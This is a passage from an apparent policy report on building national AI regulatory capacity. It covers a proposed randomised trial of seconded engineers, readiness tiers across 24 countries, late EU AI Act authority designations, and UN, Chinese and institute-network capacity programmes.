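All this evidence comes from one regulator in one country, and that regulator was unusual in letting outsiders test its methods. It could also close a factory or have its electricity cut off, powers that many AI offices would lack. And a dye works can't move abroad at short notice to avoid an honest auditor, whereas a company that rents chips can.

Pollution is also much easier to measure. An engineer can repeat a test on the same chimney a fortnight later with the same equipment, whereas AI regulators have no equally settled method. The experiments are therefore more useful to an IAIO for preventing false entries in chip registers than for judging safety reports.

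Cleaner air saves lives even if many plants still exceed the limit. Partial improvement is worth less in AI compliance if a single unlicensed training run could do serious harm.

Finally, the board was enforcing domestic law. It could recheck a reading without a foreign government's consent, and the colleges that did the rechecking were Indian. The experiments therefore provide no evidence on how well honest auditing would survive rivalry between states.

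### A trial that an AI programme could run

An AI capacity programme could learn more about its methods by using a lottery to decide who gets help first. Suppose 24 countries ask for a seconded engineer and the programme has only 12. It could draw 12 countries by lot, send each an engineer for a year and make the others wait two years. Some countries would have to wait anyway, and a lottery is a fair way to choose them. A country with a very large data centre could skip the lottery and get help first if the researchers left it out of the comparison.

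Outside testers would then measure enforcement, much as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat. With each government's consent, cooperating companies could submit 20 filings with deliberate faults, such as a chip count that did not match the purchase records. The officials would know that tests might come but not when. The testers would record whether the office noticed each fault, demanded a correction and began penalty proceedings. They would not know which countries had an engineer. Officials in a country with few genuine filings would soon recognise the fakes, so the testers could instead count the chips in a data centre there and compare the total with the register.

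Such a trial would detect only a large effect. Suppose that offices without an engineer notice 30% of the faults on average, and that the true rate varies between countries with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. With 12 countries in each group, the standard error of the difference (roughly, how far chance would typically move it) is:

√[(0.15² + 0.30 × 0.70 ÷ 20) × 2/12] ≈ 0.074, or about 7 points

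This trial would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 21 percentage points, which is 2.8 times its standard error. It would probably detect an improvement from 30% to 51% but miss one from 30% to 40%. Sending each country 100 filings instead of 20 would lower the detectable effect only to 18 points, while doubling the number of countries would lower it to 15. Small programmes would therefore learn more by running one trial together than by each sending more filings to its own few countries.

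The testers should measure each office after one year, when the engineers leave, and again after two, just before the second group receives its engineers. The later test would show whether the office could still do the work alone. The testers would also have to watch for lessons spreading between countries. In Gujarat, auditors whose work the colleges had recently rechecked became more accurate even at plants under the old rules. Officials in a waiting country might likewise learn from a neighbour's engineer, which would make the secondments look less useful than they were.

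A bigger limitation is that the participating governments would be volunteers. A government that did not want to find violations would be unlikely to invite outsiders to test whether its officials could find them, so the trial would mostly measure how help affects governments that are already willing to enforce the rules.

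## AI capacity programmes now running and what they have shown

To measure its effect on AI regulators, a programme would need a record of what each country could do before the help arrived. The World Internet Conference's November 2026 assessment provides part of that baseline for 24 countries, describing their laws, agencies and testing arrangements at the end of August. The EU is also providing evidence of how quickly 27 governments can appoint AI regulators when a law requires them to.

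### What 24 countries have in place

The researchers checked 130 yes-or-no facts about each country, such as whether it had a national AI safety institute, and grouped them into 22 indicators. For each indicator they placed the country in one of five tiers, from S at the top through A, B and C to D. They did not add up points. Each tier has its own conditions, and a country gets the highest tier whose conditions it meets. For laws and policies, the conditions are roughly these:

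- S: a cross-sector AI law, binding duties for general-purpose or generative models, rules on AI-generated content, a national strategy, ethical principles, and a penalty, ban or similar decision about a specific product
- A: at least one AI-specific rule or bill, and at least one investigation, regulatory meeting or decision about a specific product
- B: at least one AI-specific rule or bill
- C: a national strategy and ethical principles
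- D: less than that

The assessment counts tiers S and A as "relatively stable arrangements". More than half of the countries reached one of these tiers for laws and policies, but a government could reach tier A without an AI law in force. It could do so with a bill before its parliament and one investigation of a chatbot by its data-protection authority.

| Indicator | Countries in tier S or A |
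|---|---|
| Setting and updating standards | About two-thirds |
| Identifying and monitoring risks | About two-thirds |
| Laws, policies and ethical rules | More than half |
| Coordination between agencies, and dedicated regulators | More than half |
| Safety research and risk modelling | Nearly half |
| Adversarial testing and safety audits | Fewer than 40% |
| Control over the deployment of AI systems | About one-fifth |

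The figure for agencies is also generous, because a country can reach tier A without a regulator that has legal powers and needs a safety institute only for tier S. A coordinating body is enough for tier A if it publishes records of its meetings and several departments have issued AI rules together. The two-person office in the invented country might qualify by publishing its minutes and issuing a joint AI rule with the telecoms ministry.

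Control over deployment is a harder test. To reach either of the top two tiers, a country's authorities must have suspended, withdrawn or restricted an AI system since 2024. Only about five of the 24 countries had done so and also had the required legal arrangements. This test comes closer to counting penalties than anything in ICAO's scores, though a low number could also mean that few systems deserved such action.

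The sample probably makes the world look better prepared than it is. The researchers chose countries partly for the availability of public information, and 13 of the 24 are rich. Only Egypt, Ethiopia and India are lower-middle-income or low-income. Their overall readiness was similar to that of the upper-middle-income countries, but a group of three that includes India is weak evidence about a typical poor state. The smallest country in the sample, Singapore, has about six million people and is among the richest in the world.

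Binding rules for general-purpose models are much rarer than tier A ratings. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) compared rules in four areas: assessing systemic risks, evaluating models, prohibiting and monitoring dangerous uses, and reporting serious incidents. Only the EU had binding, economy-wide rules in all four. Japan and Kenya had economy-wide guidance or plans in every area but no binding law in any.

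### The EU's late regulators

The EU's AI Act leaves much of its enforcement to national governments. Each had to name two kinds of authority by 2 August 2025. A *market surveillance authority* checks AI systems on the market and acts against those that break the rules. A *notifying authority* approves and monitors the organisations that test and certify certain high-risk systems. The Act requires both to have enough staff, money and technical equipment.

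*Who Oversees AI in the EU?* (2025) found that most governments were behind schedule a week before the deadline. In March 2026 the Commission's list of national contact points covered eight of the 27 states, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tracks how governments are carrying out the Act, found that nine states had named both authorities by 17 June, more than ten months after the deadline. Another 12 had named one or announced plans, and six had named neither.

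Lack of money does not explain which states were late. The nine states that had finished were Cyprus, Denmark, Finland, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Lithuania, Malta and Slovenia. Germany, France, the Netherlands and Sweden still had only proposals or draft laws, and Austria and Belgium had appointed nobody. Slovenia has about two million people, like the invented country, and its law took effect in November 2025. Latvia, which is slightly smaller, was still considering a plan to divide the work among 12 to 14 authorities.

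Complexity does not explain it either, since Cyprus gave every role to one commissioner and Ireland designated 15 existing bodies, yet both finished. The legal method may have mattered more. Hungary used a government decree and Ireland a statutory instrument, which a minister can issue without a new act. Germany's cabinet approved a bill in February 2026 that still had to pass both chambers of parliament. This fits Börzel's account of how eastern European governments passed EU laws quickly.

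Slow legislatures and arguments about which ministry should get the job are more likely causes of these delays than inability or unwillingness to comply. Every one of these governments can choose an agency, and none had announced that it would defy the Act. Foreign trainers can do little to speed up a legislature or settle a dispute between ministries.

The Act also required governments to identify the public bodies that protect fundamental rights, and all 27 have done so. The Commission's list included 62 such bodies from the six states without an AI regulator, 20 of them in Belgium and 19 in Austria. These bodies can demand documents about high-risk systems, but most of them already existed, so a government could comply by sending the Commission a list of their names.

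The named authorities may also have too few staff to do much. Ireland's 15 bodies already had other work when the Act added AI. A count of designations doesn't show whether an authority has hired anyone who can examine a model, so at most nine states had working regulators of both kinds in June.

### Who supervises the most capable models

The EU handles the hardest technical work centrally. The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, so neither Germany nor Malta needs its own team to test them. This delegation resembles the monitoring service in the IAIO proposal, except that EU members cannot choose to do the work themselves.

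The European Commission has had the power to demand access to frontier models since 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff a few days before that date. Britain's AI Security Institute has more technical staff but no such power. A regulator needs both legal power and technical staff, and two of the best-resourced governments in the field have each been short of one.

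The Commission has begun to use its position. In November it questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). But critics in Europe complain that enforcement is too slow and under-resourced.

### Help for Europe's new supervisors

Much of the EU's help has consisted of sharing experience. The Commission funds Supervising AI by Competent Authorities, a project that the Dutch Authority for Digital Infrastructure runs with UNESCO. It is one of the few current programmes specifically for regulators.

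The project brought supervisors, policymakers and researchers together in Paris in May 2025, three months before the deadline. Three months after the deadline, it published UNESCO's *Pathways on Capacity Building for AI Supervisory Authorities* (2025), a collection of expert essays on subjects such as incident reporting, coordination between agencies, and *regulatory sandboxes*, in which firms test products under a regulator's supervision. Participants thought networks of regulators had helped authorities prepare faster. That is plausible, but the participants had chosen to attend, and the book does not compare authorities that received help with others that did not.

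One contributor, Kevin Zandermann of the Tony Blair Institute, rejects part of the aviation analogy. He argues that engineers can specify how an aircraft should behave and trace the cause when it fails, whereas an AI system's behaviour emerges from data and depends on where people use it. Regulators therefore need to keep interpreting what systems do, beyond applying a checklist. He suggests that new authorities start by appointing someone to lead oversight and building a library of past cases. Wealthier authorities could add specialist monitoring units and, eventually, real-time surveillance.

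A case library would suit the two officials in the invented country because it costs little and would survive if one of them left. Continuous interpretation would suit them less because it depends on experienced judgement, which a new office lacks. It would also be harder to audit, since an outside assessor can more easily check whether an office asked for a safety report than whether it interpreted a model's behaviour well.

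The Dutch authority that runs the project knew enough to advise regulators elsewhere, but its own role under the Act was still a proposal when the Netherlands published draft legislation in April 2026.

A government that missed the deadline could also face a formal infringement procedure, according to the European Commission's *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act*. This is the first legal step on the ladder that Tallberg described. The combination of help, a deadline and a threat had worked well for EU law in the past, but two-thirds of the members were still late ten months after the deadline. The threat may have been too distant, because a case that ends in fines usually takes years.

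### What changed in the deadlines

In May 2026 the EU postponed some of the AI Act's rules. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, attributes the delay to missing technical standards and governments' trouble setting up national oversight. The main rules for high-risk uses, such as AI in recruitment, moved from August 2026 to December 2027. Those for high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, moved from August 2027 to August 2028. The Commission's power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models still began in August 2026.

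The missing standards were a serious problem. The Commission had asked Europe's standards organisations to write them by April 2025, then extended the deadline to August 2025, but the organisations missed both dates. The first standard, on how AI companies manage quality, appeared in October 2026. Until the others are ready, inspectors have only the Act's general wording to apply, and nobody can train them to check compliance with the remaining standards.

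Chayes and Chayes would probably approve of the extra time, since they thought that many breaches were really delays. But the postponement also rewarded governments that had done nothing, by giving their regulators less to enforce for another 16 months. Slovenia gained no similar advantage from acting sooner. If governments come to expect such extensions, the next deadline will be less effective. It would have been fairer to delay only the duties that depended on missing standards and to insist that every state appoint its authorities at once.

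### What the United Nations offers

The UN's programmes reach far more countries than the EU's, but they deal mainly with the use of AI. On 1 July 2024 the General Assembly adopted a resolution, proposed by China, on international cooperation in AI capacity-building. It encourages governments to help developing countries but does not oblige any of them to pay.

The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, then wrote a report on how to finance the work. Its title, as cited in the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), refers to "innovative voluntary financing options". At the AI summit in India in February 2026, Guterres asked for a global fund of $3 billion for skills, data and affordable computing power in developing countries. That sum is a target, not money pledged, and unlike the ozone fund, the proposed fund would have no agreed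 scale of contributions.

Regulators would be cheap compared with computing power. At an assumed $30,000 a chip, the 20,000 chips in the invented data centre would cost $600 million, so $3 billion would buy enough for five such sites. If a regulator with 20 staff cost $1.2 million a year, the same money would pay for one in each of 130 countries for about 19 years:

$3,000 million ÷ (130 × $1.2 million) ≈ 19 years

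These costs are rough guesses, and a country that needed its own advanced testers would pay much more. But even if the guesses are several times too low, a fund could cover enforcement with a small share of its money and spend the rest on access.

The UN also gives every government a place to discuss AI rules through the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, first held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* listed capacity-building among the proposed themes and described it as access to AI applications, high-performance computing and related skills. Safety was a separate theme. Governments could therefore discuss access to computing in one session and AI safety in another without discussing who would inspect the computers.

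The ambassadors of Estonia and El Salvador chaired the Dialogue. Estonia is well known for its digital public services, but in June it was one of the six EU states that had named neither authority under the AI Act.

In September the UN launched a more practical tool, the Blueprint for National AI Strategies. According to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies' *UN Digital Cooperation Day 2026*, it guides a government from an initial mandate to an adopted strategy with a budget. The first country to use it is Lesotho, which has a little over two million people and started with the question of how to get computing power and infrastructure when energy and water are scarce. This may well be the right priority for Lesotho, but the strategy will do more for compliance if it also specifies who may enter any data centres that are built.

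The UN's scientific panel on AI takes a broader view of capacity. According to a summary of its November 2026 brief, the UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, a country needs effective institutions and people able to evaluate and govern AI systems, as well as computing power, models and trained people.

The panel also points to a task that small countries could do better than large ones. Users can bypass a model's safety protections more easily in some languages with little training data, so a model might pass a test written in English but give dangerous advice in the invented country's own language. The two officials could recruit native speakers to write a local version of the test. This needs far less computing power than most frontier research. Testers abroad would find the result useful, so the country could offer it in exchange for their help.

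### The network of AI institutes

Cooperation is most technical in a network of government AI institutes. The United States launched it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and it is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The World Internet Conference reports that the network's members have tested AI models together, including agents, and in February 2026 published their points of agreement on automated evaluations.

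Agreed testing methods could eventually give weak regulators tests they can borrow and trust. For now, the network mainly serves governments that can already test, because each member funds its own institute and needs staff to take part in an exercise. Kenya's founding membership shows that poorer countries can join. But Kenya has no binding AI law, so it could help find a dangerous fault in a model and still have no AI-specific power to keep that model off its market.

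### China's new organisation

China has gone furthest in creating a new institution. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), according to *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) by Xinhua, China's state news agency. The World Internet Conference gives the same number, citing a notice from the Chinese foreign ministry. The signatories included Russia, Brazil, Serbia and Cuba, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026).

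WAICO's stated purpose is to promote cooperation and make AI "beneficial, safe and fair", which could equally cover helping regulators or building data centres. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that Xi Jinping presented it as an answer to the Global South and that Guterres called it a "natural development" of an earlier Chinese initiative. It is too early to judge WAICO by its results, because signing an agreement does not give an organisation inspectors or a budget.

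*New AI initiatives create 'window of opportunity' for developing countries* (Fu, 2026) reports that China also promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI courses and seminars over five years. If 130 countries shared the places equally, each would get about eight a year. Eight well-chosen officials could transform a two-person office, but eight places at short seminars on the benefits of AI would make little difference to it. Both uses would count equally towards the 5,000.

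### Plenty of training, no standard to audit

Together, these programmes offer much more help with using AI than with enforcing rules on it:

| Programme | What it offers | Who pays or provides it | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Assembly resolution | Encouragement to cooperate | Governments, if they choose | Access and skills |
| Proposed global fund | Skills, data and computing power | Voluntary donors | Use of AI |
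| Blueprint for National AI Strategies | Help with planning and costing | A UN office | National strategy |
| China's pledge | 5,000 training and seminar places | China | General AI training |
| UNESCO and Dutch project | Advice and contacts for regulators | The EU | Enforcement |
| Network of AI institutes | Joint tests and shared methods | Member governments | Testing |

The two programmes most useful to a regulator mainly serve countries that already have a regulator or are legally required to create one. The invented country has neither a testing institute nor an EU deadline, so the help it could most easily get would probably increase the amount of AI it has to supervise.

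A deeper problem is that there is no binding international safety standard to audit a regulator against. ICAO's auditors have hundreds of questions because governments first agreed on how to license a pilot and inspect an airline. The Council of Europe's binding treaty on AI covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but does not specify which tests a frontier model must pass. Even the EU, which has binding duties for general-purpose models, had not requested a formal technical standard for them by October 2026. It relies on a code of practice, and following the code does not give a company the legal presumption of compliance that following a formal standard would.

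Without a standard, a programme can easily count the people it trained but cannot easily show that they now do the job properly. The World Internet Conference's indicator for capacity-building has this weakness because it gives credit for running courses, helping other countries and publishing tools, whether or not any regulator improves. Elsewhere, the same assessment suggests a better measure, which is whether countries use, maintain and update the tools they receive. A programme could start measuring that now, before governments agree on a standard.

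Finland and Norway have led a call for an international body to monitor AI safety, signed by 20 other countries and backed by the EU, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. The United States opposes international regulation, arguing that it would hold back innovation. Finland is also one of the nine EU states that had named both their authorities, so it has acted domestically as well.

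### The case for access first

Many governments and development agencies would reply that poor countries need AI before they need AI inspectors. Jason Slater, who heads digital work at the UN Industrial Development Organization, told Fu that he had found strong interest in Sierra Leone in using AI for farming, renewable energy and critical minerals. To use it in these ways, the country needed technology, computing power, skills and clear rules on data. The UN panel's brief also finds that AI tools for particular tasks in health and agriculture already have documented benefits.

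There is a good argument for this order. An inspector in a country with no data centre has nothing to inspect, and her training will soon be out of date. Officials who use AI in their own work learn where it fails. A parliament is also more likely to pay for a regulator once voters stand to gain from AI, and a government may reasonably resent being asked to police an industry whose profits go elsewhere.

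This is probably right about frontier training for most countries, because they host no large cluster. It is less convincing for consumer harms such as fraud, since people almost everywhere can already use AI services over the internet. It is also a poor guide for a country about to host a large data centre, because an operator can fill a building with chips much faster than a government can create a regulator, as the EU's experience suggests.

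A government can best obtain legal powers over a data centre before construction starts, when the company needs land, electricity and a permit. In return, it can demand a right of entry and a register of chips. Once the data centre is open and the operator is paying taxes, the operator can threaten to leave. A donor that pays for computing power could make the same demands a condition of its grant. The country would still get access to computing power first, but its officials would have the right to enter the data centre.

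### Help that ties a regulator to its supplier

The United States, China, the EU and the UN all offer something that a poor country could use, and the first three have an interest in how the country uses it. A US executive order of July 2025 promotes exports of complete AI packages, from chips and data centres to models and security. One of its stated aims is to have American technology, standards and governance models adopted worldwide. China hosts WAICO's headquarters in Shanghai and is a large exporter of digital equipment. The UNESCO project prepares officials to supervise AI under the EU's AI Act and similar laws elsewhere.

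The help is still genuine. American systems are among the best available, Chinese training is open to countries that few others assist, and the EU has the most experience of writing binding AI law. UN agencies may be more neutral, but they have less technology of their own and often rely on partners. A Microsoft data-centre director moderated the session that launched the UN's Blueprint, and the panel included an executive of G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates. Both companies sell what Lesotho's strategy might recommend buying, though their presence at the launch does not show that either influenced it.

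Suppose one foreign company builds the data centre in the invented country, runs the government's email and trains the two officials to read the company's activity logs. A year later, the officials suspect that the company has hosted an unlicensed training run. Only the company has taught them to interpret the format the evidence is in, and a serious dispute with it could disrupt their own ministry. The problem is the same whether the company is American or Chinese. A donor could check for this by asking whether the officials could inspect a rival supplier's data centre with the skills and tools they have.

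The invented country could reduce the risk by taking courses from more than one provider and using open testing software that its own staff can maintain. The World Internet Conference recommends such tools, with materials in local languages. Slater said that UN bodies would be partners of WAICO, but added, "We will observe, we will wait and see." It might be sensible for a small state to do the same, and it can wait longer if it has no data centre yet.

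Dependence on another government's rules is harder to notice. Copying the EU's AI Act would save the two officials months of drafting and make compliance easier for companies that already follow it. But if they had copied it in 2025 with the original dates, they would have had to decide in 2026 whether to follow the EU in postponing the high-risk rules. Their government would have had no vote on the EU's change, and they would still have been waiting for Europe's standards organisations to write the technical requirements.
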